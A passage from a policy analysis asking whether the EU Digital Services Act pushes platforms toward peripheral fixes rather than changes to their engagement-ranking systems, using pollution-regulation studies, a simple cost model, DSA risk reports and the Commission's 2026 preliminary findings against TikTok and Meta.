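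Evidence from factories suggests that this difference matters. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) analysed 16 years of toxic-release reports from nearly 6,500 US manufacturing plants. Some states charged plants a filing fee based on the number of chemicals they reported, and some penalised plants that failed to report. In response, plants changed their releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

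Regulators of platforms and AI models can see more than the public can, because they can demand internal data and explanations. But they need to know which data to ask for and have the staff to analyse them. According to the Oversight Board, most DSA auditors checked the firm's process but not the substance. Bad forecasts are easier to detect in banking, because later losses can expose them, but some banks have still underreported their risk.

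This premise also doesn't establish the conclusion by itself. A regulator that can't measure effects will tend to accept whatever a firm can easily demonstrate, and that might include a core change. A platform could announce that it had rebuilt its ranking formula even if the new formula picked almost the same posts. The premise implies that firms will choose cheap measures that are easy to show, but premise 1 is needed to conclude that those measures will be peripheral. Peripheral fixes are somewhat easier to show, since anyone can take a screenshot of a label but outsiders can't see that a model has been retrained.

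### Premise 4: firms choose the cheapest measure likely to pass

Coglianese and Lazer assume this premise, but research inside firms shows more variation. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash's 2005 account of a research conference, describes Robert Kagan's research on paper and pulp mills in North America, Australia and New Zealand. Kagan sorted the firms into five types. "True believers" invested in the best available practices and looked for ways to exceed the law, while "environmental laggards" resisted even their basic obligations. The other three types, environmental strategists, committed compliers and reluctant compliers, fell between these. The more committed firms also had better environmental results, other things being equal.

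This is a problem for a premise about firms in general, because the mills sold similar products and still behaved differently. But going beyond the law can save a firm money. Innes and Sam (2008) studied a US programme from the 1990s in which companies volunteered to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. They found that firms acted partly to get easier treatment from enforcement agencies, deter boycotts and head off new regulation, but found no sign that firms did it to win over green consumers. Most of this behaviour fits the premise if "cost" includes future inspections, boycotts and stricter laws.

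Managers' interests can also differ from the firm's. Krawiec notes that managers may receive the benefits of misconduct while bearing few of the losses. A product manager whose bonus depends on this year's growth has little reason to fear a fine that may arrive in four years, after they have left the job. Managers could therefore reject a core change even if it would save the shareholders money.

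A more defensible version of the premise is that cost is a major factor when firms choose among measures likely to pass, and that its importance varies from firm to firm.

### A simple model of the choice

Premises 1, 3 and 4 fit into one formula. Let m be a measure, C(m) its cost to the firm, q(m) the probability that the regulator rejects it, and F the penalty for rejection. The firm chooses the measure with the lowest expected cost:

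C(m) + q(m) × F

The formula doesn't include harm to users. A measure's effectiveness matters to the firm only if it lowers q, and under premise 3 it may not lower q by much.

The numbers in this example are invented. The platform with €20 billion in revenue can add user controls for €20 million, with a 20% chance that the regulator rejects them. Or it can redesign its ranking system for €400 million, mostly in lost advertising, with a 2% chance of rejection. The penalty is €1 billion.

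| Case (€ million) | Controls | Redesign | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 220 | 400 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 420 | Controls |
| Penalty rises to €3 billion | 20 + 0.2 × 3,000 = 620 | 400 + 0.02 × 3,000 = 460 | Redesign |
| Chance of rejecting controls rises to 40% | 20 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 420 | 420 | Neither |
| Redesign costs only €100 million | 220 | 100 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 120 | Redesign |

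The redesign costs €380 million more than the controls and reduces the chance of a penalty by 18 percentage points, so it is worth the money only if the penalty exceeds about €2.1 billion (€380 million ÷ 0.18). If the chance of rejecting the controls doubles to 40%, that threshold falls to €1 billion, which is the penalty assumed here, and the two options cost the same. For this firm, doubling the regulator's ability to spot weak controls does slightly more to favour the redesign than doubling the fine.

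If the regulator would respond to failed controls by both fining the firm and making it carry out the redesign, the expected cost of trying the controls first rises to 20 + 0.2 × (1,000 + 400), or €300 million. That is still €120 million less than redesigning at once, so the firm does better to try the controls first, even though it may have to do both.

The DSA caps fines at 6% of worldwide turnover, which would be €1.2 billion for this platform, so a single fine could not reach the €2.1 billion threshold. A larger company would face a larger maximum fine, but a 2% loss of revenue would also cost it more. At the maximum fine, the lower risk of rejection is worth 0.18 × 6%, or about 1.1% of turnover. The firm also saves 0.1% of turnover by not building the controls, so the redesign pays only if it costs less than about 1.2% of turnover.

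Confining the redesign to the EU changes the result, because the firm then loses revenue only there, while the fine still depends on worldwide turnover. If a quarter of the firm's revenue comes from the EU, the 2% loss falls from €400 million to €100 million, and the redesign is clearly the better choice, as the last row of the table shows. The argument for peripheral fixes is therefore weaker when a platform can run a different ranking system in each region.

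In the model, the chance of rejection is a known number. In practice, the firm has to guess, and it has few decisions to go on when a law is new. Each decision against one platform's controls should make other platforms less confident in their own. The first few cases under a law could therefore influence many more firms than those fined.

### What factories did when they had the choice

The most serious evidence against the argument comes from manufacturing, where firms face a similar choice. *End-of-pipe* equipment, such as a chimney filter, resembles a peripheral fix because it captures pollution after the process has created it. *Cleaner production* resembles a core change because it changes the process so that it creates less pollution. If firms avoided core changes whenever they could, a law that only required them to write a plan should lead them mostly to install end-of-pipe equipment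 or do nothing.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested such laws. During the 1990s, 14 US states began to require plants that used toxic chemicals to review their production and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. Bennear followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared those under the planning laws with those in other states. She accounted for other differences, including the plants' characteristics, other regulations and how much each state's residents cared about the environment.

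Stavins and Miller, whose project produced the study, report that plants under the planning laws cut their toxic releases by 30% more than other plants did. Coglianese and Nash report the difference as nearly 60,000 pounds per plant. Plants under the laws were also more likely to adopt *source reduction*, which means creating less waste in the first place. This second result is harder to reconcile with the argument because source reduction happens inside the process.

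Coglianese and Nash explain how a planning rule can have this effect. Looking for savings costs money, so a firm may leave some undiscovered. Suppose it costs $50,000 to study how a plant uses solvents, and the study would find savings of $40,000 on average. The plant wouldn't do the study voluntarily. If the law requires the study, the plant has to spend the $50,000 whether or not it acts on the findings, so it has good reason to take the savings.

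But source reduction doesn't always change the core process. Under the US Pollution Prevention Act of 1990, it includes redesigning products and substituting raw materials, as well as improving housekeeping, maintenance and staff training. A plant that fixes leaking valves reduces pollution at the source without changing how it makes anything. The overall increase could therefore include many small repairs and few redesigns.

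Reported releases can also fall more than actual releases, because plants had to report a chemical only if they used more than a set amount of it. Stavins and Miller give the example of a plant that releases 500 pounds of each of two chemicals in one year. The next year it releases 495 pounds of the first and stops reporting the second because its use has fallen below the threshold. Its reported releases drop from 1,000 pounds to 495, but it may still be releasing as much as 995. They estimate that this effect may account for up to 40% of the observed decline in Massachusetts, which had one of the planning laws. The effect would distort Bennear's comparison between states only if plants under planning laws fell below the thresholds more often than other plants. That could happen, since a plant that plans to use less of a chemical is more likely to end up just under the threshold.

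Bui and Kapon found a smaller effect, with state pollution-prevention programmes reducing a plant's average annual releases by 11% to 15%. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because Bui and Kapon looked at a broader mix of programmes, including technical advice, grants, awards and reporting penalties. They also warn that research on voluntary environmental programmes has produced conflicting results, sometimes for the same programme. Still, both studies found effects in the same direction, and neither suggests that factories merely wrote and filed plans.

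At first, the international evidence looks even worse for the argument. In a 2004 working paper, *End-of-Pipe or Cleaner Production?* (published in a journal in 2007), Frondel, Horbach and Rennings used an OECD survey of industrial facilities in seven countries and found that 76.8% of the facilities reported investing mainly in cleaner production. They called this surprising.

Among the facilities studied, stricter environmental policy and regulatory measures were associated with end-of-pipe equipment, while cost savings and management systems were associated with cleaner production. So the facilities seem to have changed their processes mostly when they stood to save money, and to have added equipment under legal pressure. This is close to what premises 1 and 4 imply.

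The facilities described their own investments, and some may have stretched the term "cleaner production" because it sounds better than "end-of-pipe equipment". The survey also shows only correlations. The link between regulation and end-of-pipe equipment might come from rules that required such equipment, leaving the facilities no choice. Most of the measures changed how a facility made its products, not the products themselves. A feed's ranking system is hard to classify this way because it is both the process and much of the product. If firms are more reluctant to change a product than a process, the 76.8% figure overstates how willing platforms are to change.

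In the formula, the factories' behaviour depends mainly on C(m). Plants pay for the toxic chemicals they use, and what goes up the chimney is partly wasted material, so the savings from using less can make the cost of a core change small or even negative. When the cost stays high, planning doesn't seem to help much. In Stavins and Miller's analysis, plants that find it expensive to cut pollution won't do more just because the law requires them to plan. Many participants at Coglianese and Nash's conference thought that the largest environmental improvements need heavy investment or a different business strategy, and they doubted that planning rules alone would produce either.

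Firms will therefore change the core process under a flexible law when the change saves them money, as when a factory wastes less solvent, or when it costs little enough to be worth the lower risk of a penalty. Some core changes to AI products should meet that condition. Post-training that makes a chatbot more accurate may reduce a risk and attract customers, and a developer can include it in a model it was going to train anyway. Changes to ranking by predicted engagement are less likely to meet the condition, because a platform whose users scroll less at night has fewer advertisements to sell.

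## What online platforms report doing

If the cost argument is right, platforms will be slowest to change their ranking by predicted engagement. The risk reports they publish under the DSA are the main public record for checking this. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025), 19 platforms and search engines published their first reports in late 2024. More followed in November 2025 and late 2026.

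### How a risk report works

A platform usually starts with an *inherent* rating, which combines how severe and how likely a harm would be without safeguards. It then lists its measures and gives a *residual* rating for the risk it thinks remains. The drop between the two ratings is the platform's own estimate of how much its measures reduce the risk.

Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, gives examples from the 2024 reports. Pinterest rated the spread of illegal content as a medium risk before accounting for its controls and a low risk after. Facebook rated the risk from child sexual abuse material at tier 5, hate speech at tier 4 and intellectual property infringement at tier 2 before mitigation, and rated all three at tier 2 afterwards.

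These ratings are hard to compare across platforms. TikTok, Meta, LinkedIn and X each score severity on five levels, Snapchat uses three, and Google has no scale. The scales also run in different directions. A higher tier means a more severe risk at Facebook, but Tier 1 is the most severe at X, according to ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026). ECNL, a civil society organisation based in The Hague, adds that X doesn't disclose its criteria for assigning risks to tiers.

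Platforms also differ in how finely they divide the risks. In an early report, Meta rated 122 individual risks before and after mitigation, according to Tech Policy Press' *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*. TikTok rates much broader categories, which makes it harder to connect a lower rating to any one measure.

### TikTok and "Concentrated Content"

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok's 2025 report deals with "Concentrated Content", TikTok's term for similar videos that a user sees repeatedly. TikTok accepts that interest-based recommendations can narrow what a user sees, that repeated viewing can harm well-being even if every video complies with its rules, and that recommender systems may contribute to extended use. TikTok has therefore named its core model, the recommender system, as a possible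 source of the harm.

TikTok doesn't rate Concentrated Content separately, but includes it in a category called "Online Engagement Risks", along with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. TikTok rated the category's severity as Medium-High and its probability as Likely, which gave an inherent risk of Medium-High. After mitigation, the rating fell to Medium. Each rating covers all the harms in the category, for both minors and adults, so better handling of dangerous challenges could lower the score even if teenagers saw just as many dieting videos in a row.

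In *Measuring Risk*, Chapman and Steinberg (2026) summarised the main measures TikTok lists for its recommender system and for online engagement. The table sorts them by where they act.

| Measure in TikTok's 2025 report | Classification |
|---|---|
| Default privacy settings for users aged 13–15 and 16–17 | Change to basic design |
| "Manage Topics" tool and keyword filters | Peripheral fix |
| Age limits on live streaming and on tools for reusing other people's videos | Peripheral fix |
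| Rules that ban or age-restrict some content on self-harm, eating disorders and dangerous challenges | Peripheral fix |
| Keeping some topics, and all videos by under-16s, out of the For You feed | Peripheral fix |
| Dispersion of repeated topics | Core change or peripheral fix, depending on how TikTok built it |
| Family Pairing, including a "Time Away" block that parents can set | Peripheral fix |
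| Limits on direct messages for minors | Peripheral fix |
| Limits on push notifications for minors | Change to basic design |
| Teen Safety Center, well-being guide and information on online challenges | Peripheral fix |
| Screen-time dashboard, well-being prompts and wind-down feature | Peripheral fix |

Eight of the eleven entries are peripheral fixes, two change the basic design, and one could be a core change. Splitting or merging entries would change these counts. The classification of Manage Topics is also debatable, because it would be an optional core change if adjusting its settings altered the scores that rank a user's feed. Even if it is included, there are only two possible core changes, although TikTok itself links the risk to its recommendations.

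TikTok's list of measures against excessive use has also been stable. Isola's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* compares platforms' reports from 2023 to 2025. TikTok had no category for excessive use in 2023, added one for online well-being in 2024, and renamed it "online engagement" in 2025. Its account of the risk came to include more about its own design. Apart from new specialist teams, its measures against the risk hardly changed between 2024 and 2025. According to Amnesty International, TikTok already had dispersion, content rules, filters and a button for resetting the feed in 2023.

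### What the dispersion models do

The dispersion models are the most important entry in the table because they change what the For You feed recommends without the user having to do anything. They are meant to keep the feed from showing many similar videos in a row on themes that TikTok allows but considers potentially harmful in large amounts. Chapman and Steinberg list borderline extreme dieting and fitness, adult nudity and sexual activity, and mental health narratives among these themes.

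Like the cap on repeated topics, dispersion is a core change only if it works inside the ranking score rather than after it. TikTok's published description doesn't make clear which it does.

It also leaves out how much repetition the models allow. Isola found only a statement that TikTok "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". This setting could make a large difference, even between rules that a platform could truthfully describe as dispersion. Suppose a user watches 100 videos in an evening, and the ranking system would have made 30 of them about dieting. A rule against two dieting videos in a row could leave all 30 in the feed, spread among the others. A limit of one in every 20 would cut them to five.

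Amnesty International says its 2023 research found that young users were exposed to systemic risks despite these measures. This is reason to doubt that dispersion had solved the problem, but it doesn't show how much worse the feed would have been without dispersion.

### The evidence for a lower rating

TikTok supports the Medium rating partly with the number of videos it removed. From July 2024 to March 2025, it took down 20,766 user-reported videos under its suicide and self-harm policy and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities and challenges. Isola points out that dispersion deals with videos that TikTok has no reason to remove. Readers therefore can't tell from the number of removals whether a user still gets a fifth permitted video on the same theme.

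TikTok also reports that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered a hashtag or keyword by March 2025. TikTok is above the DSA's threshold of 45 million monthly users, so that is at most about 6% of its users in the EU. The figure doesn't show what they filtered, whether they were the users most at risk, or whether they then saw fewer harmful videos.

TikTok could measure repeated exposure by counting how many teenagers saw, say, ten or more videos on one sensitive theme within an hour. It could then compare randomly chosen groups with dispersion on and off. This would test whether dispersion reduces the harm it is meant to reduce, and TikTok needs much of the same viewing data to personalise the feed.

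Meta's evidence has a similar weakness. Chapman and Steinberg note that Facebook removed 6.8 million pieces of content under its suicide, self-injury and eating disorder rules in the first quarter of 2025, and found 98.9% of them before anyone reported them. But that percentage covers only content that Facebook removed, so it doesn't measure how much Facebook missed.

### Ranking changes that platforms do report

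Some platforms say they have changed their ranking to reduce risk. The clearest case is Meta, whose 2024 reports describe giving shares and comments a smaller role in spreading posts on sensitive topics. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) quotes the passage and treats it as an acknowledgement that such a change can work. Meta's change is a core change, and the cost argument predicts the most resistance to changes like this one, which reduce the influence of engagement.

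Meta deserves credit for adjusting its ranking, but its description has too little detail to show how much the feed changed. Outsiders would need to know which topics count as sensitive, how far the weights fell, and how many fewer people saw harmful posts. Meta may also have given up little if those topics were a minor part of the feed. The change may have predated the DSA, in which case it shows that Meta will adjust its ranking but not that the law caused it to.

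Google says that ranking high-quality and trustworthy content higher is a more proportionate response to harmful content than removing the harmful content. Microsoft says much the same about Bing's efforts to put good sources first. These are also core changes, but they are consistent with the cost argument. People use a search engine to find good information, so better ranking improves the product as well as reducing a risk.

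Unusually, Google explicitly considered whether YouTube's features could encourage behavioural addiction in children. It responded with break and bedtime reminders, which are peripheral fixes. It also switched autoplay off for supervised accounts and in the YouTube Kids app, which changes the basic design. Google did not explain how it had tested any of these measures.

The Coordination Group also describes a study of YouTube's recommendations that simulated a 13-year-old girl in Ireland watching a video about eating disorders for the first time. About a third of the videos YouTube then suggested contained harmful eating disorder content, and nearly three-quarters were about eating disorders or weight loss. One simulated viewer can't represent YouTube's teenage audience, but the result shows that a general policy of favouring quality can fail to interrupt a series of harmful recommendations.

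### What outside readers found

The Coordination Group, a network of civil society organisations, read the first published reports from Google Search, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. It found that the reports focused on what users post and do, and much less on the platforms' design. For example, X named heavy social media use as a possible cause of depression and anxiety, but the mitigation it offered was a ban on promoting suicide or self-harm. That ban might reduce some harm, but it does little to address heavy use.

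The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, reached a similar conclusion in May 2025 from its reviews of the first assessments and audits. Snap, for instance, wrote seven pages on physical and mental well-being, mostly about harmful content. It didn't consider whether disappearing messages, its map of users' locations or its friend suggestions could encourage unhealthy use or unwanted contact. The Institute also found that the first reports contained no new information on how well the measures worked.

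Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026) examined whether the reports of November 2025 had improved. Liberties is a civil liberties group, and the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) is a network of organisations that support democracy. They studied only the risks to elections and civic debate, and graded each company against four benchmarks on a five-point scale from "very weak" to "very strong".

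| Company | Treats its own design as a source of risk | Breadth of civic risks covered | Outsiders can assess the measures | Openness about governance and outside advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Weak | Weak | Very weak | Weak |
| Google | Weak | Limited | Weak | Limited |
| LinkedIn | Limited | Weak | Weak | Limited |
| TikTok | Limited | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| X | Limited | Limited | Weak | Weak |

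No company scored above "limited", the middle grade, on any benchmark. Grades were lowest on the third benchmark, because the companies listed many measures but gave no starting levels of harm, measurable outcomes or comparison with alternatives. The grades are judgements by Liberties and EPD. Another reader might, for example, give TikTok a higher grade for its account of its recommender system, which the two groups found clearer than most.

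ECNL read three rounds of reports, from 2023 to 2025, for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, focusing on fundamental rights. It found that the later reports were better organised but that their content had not meaningfully improved. ECNL also writes that platforms share no information about their algorithms, except those used for automated content moderation. This is slightly overstated, since TikTok discusses dispersion and Meta discusses shares and comments. But neither company disclosed enough for an outsider to judge the effect.

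ECNL's argument is stronger when it examines the figures that platforms do publish. X supported its claim of "robust and proactive" measures with data on a label that restricts a post's reach. Users appealed about 2% of these labels, and X reversed 1% of the decisions they appealed, or about 200 appeals and two reversals for every 10,000 labelled posts. X took this as evidence of roughly 99% accuracy, but the figure does not account for mistakes that nobody appealed or posts that should have had the label.

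YouTube reversed 247,357 of the 483,750 moderation decisions that users challenged in the first half of 2025, or just over half. People are more likely to appeal when they think the platform is wrong, so YouTube's overall error rate is probably much lower. Still, ECNL found that YouTube's risk report did not seriously discuss why so many appeals succeeded.

What to Fix's *De-Risking Social Media Monetisation* (2026) found that platforms had not adequately assessed the risks of services that let people earn money from their posts. The platforms had launched or retired several of these services during the reporting period. Payments can encourage people to make the kind of content that a platform's other measures are meant to limit.

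Most of these readers campaign for stricter platform rules, and their findings overlap partly because they work together. For example, ECNL belongs to the Coordination Group, which used ECNL's review of the first reports in its own analysis. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be. But anyone can check whether a report contains a baseline or an outcome measure, so the finding that platforms publish little evidence of effectiveness is more reliable than any conclusion about why they chose their measures.

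### A catalogue without a verdict

The national regulators could have supplied some of the missing judgement in the yearly report that the DSA requires from their joint body, the European Board for Digital Services. The first report, in November 2025, instead summarised what platforms do and what civil society groups suggest for most of the measures in Article 35. It covered the measures for protecting children under the other categories.

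Watolla's main criticism is that the Board listed these measures without considering whether they are reasonable, proportionate or effective. The Board cautioned that they were not "best or necessarily even good practices", and that the report did not assess compliance. Watolla argues that the report is therefore little more than a summary of what platforms, researchers and campaigners had already published. She wants later editions to connect each measure to a particular risk and include evidence of whether it works.

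The Board may have had good reason not to praise or rank the platforms' measures. The European Commission was investigating several platforms, and praise for a measure in an official report could have helped a firm defend that measure. The platforms had also published so little data on effectiveness that the Board may not have been able to rank the measures from the public reports.

But silence also has risks. Liberties and EPD warn that platforms may conclude from the Board's approach that regulators will be patient and that small procedural improvements are enough. Auditors may also come to accept screen-time tools because every platform lists them, much as the judges in Edelman's research came to accept employers' grievance procedures.

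### The reports of late 2026

The latest reports cover more risks and refer to more detailed official guidance. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their child protection with guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. Meta said it had "fully integrated" the guidelines. Snapchat added the risks of under-13s using its service and criminals recruiting children. Most companies had treated generative AI as an emerging threat a year earlier. It now appears across many categories of harm, although X discusses fake intimate images mostly as something people make elsewhere.

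These changes broaden the assessments, but they don't show that platforms have become more willing to alter their ranking. Scott and Jahangir trace the guidelines on minors, age checks, generative AI and scams across 12 services. A platform could respond to all of these with fixes that leave its ranking unchanged. TikTok, for example, reports that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Nobody outside the company can tell how many it missed without knowing the total number of AI-generated videos on TikTok.

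The clearest disagreement in the new reports is over age verification. Pornhub again refused to introduce it across its site, arguing that it would drive people to less safe services and create privacy risks for adults. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that reasoning and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. So a firm that can choose its own measures may resist even an access limit that leaves its core model unchanged, if it expects the limit to turn away many users.

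Some companies had not yet published their 2026 reports when Scott and Jahangir's article appeared on 1 December. A general phrase such as Meta's "fully integrated" could also conceal a ranking change. For now, the evidence from late 2026 suggests wider assessments and more attention to children, but not a general move towards core changes.

### From a list of measures to a firm's reasons

TikTok's long list of peripheral fixes fits the prediction that firms avoid core changes, but it doesn't prove that TikTok considered and rejected a different ranking system. The reports also don't list every mitigation. Meta offers reminders to take a break, for instance, but Chapman and Steinberg found no mention of them in its DSA assessment. A platform might also leave out a ranking change, or describe it vaguely to protect a trade secret.

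A company that had made its feed safer would normally want credit for it. But Meta and TikTok face hundreds of US lawsuits over harm to young users, and reporting that a new ranking formula reduced compulsive use could help plaintiffs argue that the old formula caused it. A report that lists no core changes is therefore some evidence that the company made few, but not very strong evidence.

No published study appears to have counted platforms' measures by type. The largest count in this area covers moderation actions, such as removing a post or restricting an account. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.58 billion of these actions, which eight social media platforms reported over eight months around the 2024 European elections. They found no meaningful change in the platforms' moderation patterns, but caution that the structure of the database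 might have hidden one. Even a complete record of moderation actions wouldn't show how often a platform changed its ranking.

Researchers could produce a better count from Open Terms Archive's *DSA Systemic Risks Reports Archive*, which holds most of the reports from 2023 to 2025, many as searchable text. They could classify each measure, have a second person check the classification, and record whether the measure applied to all users or only to those who switched it on.

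Internal documents are more useful than the risk reports for learning why a firm chose a measure. Some became public through the US lawsuits, and Chapman and Steinberg compared them with the risk reports. When TikTok developed its screen-time tools, its global head of research and development indicated that the company could accept a 5% drop in time spent among groups such as minors and excessive users. For a teenager using TikTok four hours a day, that is 12 minutes. Product teams then tracked whether the tools stayed within that limit, and one employee warned that they could reduce advertising revenue.

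This is close to a standing rule against measures that reduce engagement too much. It also suggests that TikTok had much better evidence than it published. For example, the company tracked adoption of each tool and found that only about 1.5% of users had turned on screen-time breaks between January 2024 and January 2025.

Meta seems to have set limits for its core model too. The plaintiffs say internal documents show that Meta allowed a ranking change to worsen a safety measure by up to 0.24% for teenagers and 0.1% for users in general. If that reading is right, Meta was measuring how ranking changes affected safety and deciding how much worse it could get. Regulators would learn far more from figures like these than from the number of posts Meta removed.

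Most of the documents concern US users, some are several years old, and the plaintiffs selected much of what has become public. The companies say they have not yet had a full chance to present their side. TikTok's 5% limit applied to screen-time tools, which are peripheral fixes. Since TikTok capped the viewing time it would lose to those tools, it would probably have been wary of a ranking change that reduced viewing time by more, but Chapman and Steinberg report that the documents have so far revealed little about its recommender system.

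## What the European Commission found when it examined those measures

The European Commission can demand internal company data that outsiders never see. In three cases in 2026, it used such data and told the platform that its chosen measures probably breached the DSA. The first case concerned TikTok's addictive design, the second Instagram and Facebook, and the third TikTok's For You feed.

### What a preliminary finding is

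A preliminary finding is closer to a charge than to a verdict. After opening formal proceedings and gathering evidence, the Commission tells the firm which duties it seems to have breached. The firm can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services. The Commission may then issue a non-compliance decision, with or without a fine, accept commitments from the firm and make them binding, or drop the case.

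*Just One More Video…* (2026), a Verfassungsblog commentary by three legal scholars, noted almost a month after the first findings that the Commission had yet to publish their full text. The press releases give the Commission's conclusions but hardly any of its measurements.

By mid-November 2026, none of the three cases had ended in a final decision or a settlement. On 16 November, Dittmer (2026) wrote in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that TikTok still had to respond formally to the newest findings. A fine could follow in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026).

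### TikTok's addictive design, February 2026

On 6 February, the European Commission alleged that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations encourage compulsive use by constantly rewarding people with new videos. It also said that TikTok had disregarded important warning signs in its risk assessment, such as how often people open the app and how long minors use it at night. According to Verfassungsblog, an EU spokesperson has claimed that after midnight, 13- to 18-year-olds use TikTok far more than any other platform.

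The Commission mainly criticized two peripheral fixes, screen-time tools and parental controls. It thought users could dismiss the screen-time tools too easily, and that parental controls might fail because parents need time and skill to set them up.

The Commission wanted TikTok to disable features such as infinite scroll "over time", adapt its recommender system, and introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night. It did not say how the recommender system should change, so adjusting one weight in the ranking formula or rebuilding the whole feed would count as adapting it.

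### Instagram and Facebook, July 2026

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) makes allegations against Meta that closely resemble those against TikTok. The Commission said that Meta had disregarded information about minors' use at night and had failed to consider how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use. The second allegation comes close to a complaint about the core model's objective.

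Meta had chosen time-management tools, parental controls, and a separate "safety centre" page with tips and links to mental health resources. The Commission didn't think the page reduced the risk enough, and it made the same complaint about parental controls as in the TikTok case. Meta turns some of the time-management tools on by default for teenagers, so low take-up can't explain why those tools failed. The Commission's explanation was that teenagers dismiss them. If a reminder appears for every teenager after an hour and nine in ten dismiss it, it can stop at most a tenth of them from scrolling on.

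The Commission also cited research by a centre that New York University runs with Northeastern University. The centre found that 66% of Instagram's safety tools for young people either didn't work or were too hard to find, according to NYU Tandon's *Facebook and Instagram's 'Addictive Design' May Violate European Law, EU Commission Finds*. This is evidence that Meta's peripheral fixes were poor, but it doesn't prove that such fixes can't work, because Meta could repair a broken tool or move a hidden one without redesigning anything else.

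The Commission asked Meta to change its design by disabling autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introducing effective screen-time breaks, and making its recommender systems "less engagement-oriented". Meta had already reported giving comments and shares less influence on sensitive topics. The Commission didn't discuss that change in its announcement, and compulsive scrolling can involve any topic, not just sensitive ones.

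### The For You feed, November 2026

The third case concerns the core model most directly. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a feedback loop in which the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The alleged harms include anxiety, lower self-esteem and worsening eating disorders, according to The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok's algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026).

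Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, gives the fullest account of the evidence. Officials obtained internal documents and data from TikTok, and psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design helped them study about 20,000 videos. The officials chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, because they thought the harm came from repetition. TikTok therefore couldn't resolve the complaint by removing more rule-breaking videos.

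The officials kept their testing methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking how the Commission measured repetition. Amnesty International's research offers some independent support. Dittmer, who took part in the research, says that in less than an hour a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream that included suicidal content.

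TikTok's main measure against repetition was dispersion, which is meant to break up runs of similar videos. Users could also refresh the feed or mark a video "not interested". According to Martin, the Commission found that dispersion was ineffective, refreshing helped only briefly, and "not interested" stopped working after a while. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) reports that the Commission blamed the button's weakness on the ranking algorithm, which it said puts viewing time ahead of a user's choice to see less of something.

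A simplified formula with invented weights shows how that could happen:

score = 0.02 × predicted seconds watched + P(like) − 0.5 × P(not interested)

Suppose a user has often pressed "not interested" on dieting videos but still tends to watch them. The model predicts she will watch the next one for 30 seconds, with a 5% chance of liking it and a 40% chance of pressing "not interested". For a football video, it predicts 12 seconds of watching, a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a "not interested".

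| Ranking formula | Dieting video | Football video | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.45 | 0.33 | Dieting |
| Viewing time removed | −0.15 | 0.09 | Football |
| Viewing time kept, weight on "not interested" doubled | 0.25 | 0.32 | Football |

The Commission asked TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal and to rely more on users' stated preferences. In this example, doubling the weight on the button also puts football first, so TikTok could argue that a smaller change to the core model would be enough. Whether it would be enough in practice depends on the real weights.

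Removing viewing time from the formula might also leave some of its influence in place, because the model could still use a person's viewing history to predict what she will like. Even without any viewing data, the feed could still recommend more sad videos to a teenager who keeps liking them. Stated preferences help only if people provide them. TikTok has 170 million users in the EU, according to Verfassungsblog, so the 2.6 million who had filtered a hashtag or keyword are about 1.5% of them.

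The finding on dispersion is hard to use as evidence against peripheral fixes, because TikTok hasn't made clear whether dispersion works inside the ranking score or after it. If it works inside the score, TikTok had already changed the core model, and the Commission found that change too weak.

### Sorting the requested changes

| Change the Commission asked for | Case | Classification |
|---|---|---|
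| Disable infinite scroll | TikTok, February; Meta, July | Change to basic design |
| Disable autoplay by default | Meta, July | Change to basic design |
| Introduce effective screen-time breaks | TikTok, February; Meta, July | Peripheral fix |
| Adapt the recommender system | TikTok, February | Core change, with no details |
| Make the recommender systems less engagement-oriented | Meta, July | Core change |
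| Rely more on stated preferences | TikTok, November | Core change |
| Stop using viewing time as a signal | TikTok, November | Core change |
| Make user controls easier to find and use | TikTok, November | Peripheral fix |
| Test the algorithm regularly | TikTok, November | Internal process; changes nothing by itself |

The Commission asked for a core change in every case, and its requests became more specific. In February it wanted TikTok to adapt the recommender system, and in November it named the signal TikTok should stop using. It also asked for better peripheral fixes each time, so it seems to see some value in them.

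One Commission official told journalists that the November case was "addressing a business model" built on engagement. TikTok could make every change in the table and still earn its money from advertising, although it would probably earn less if it showed people fewer videos they can't stop watching.

### How the firms can answer

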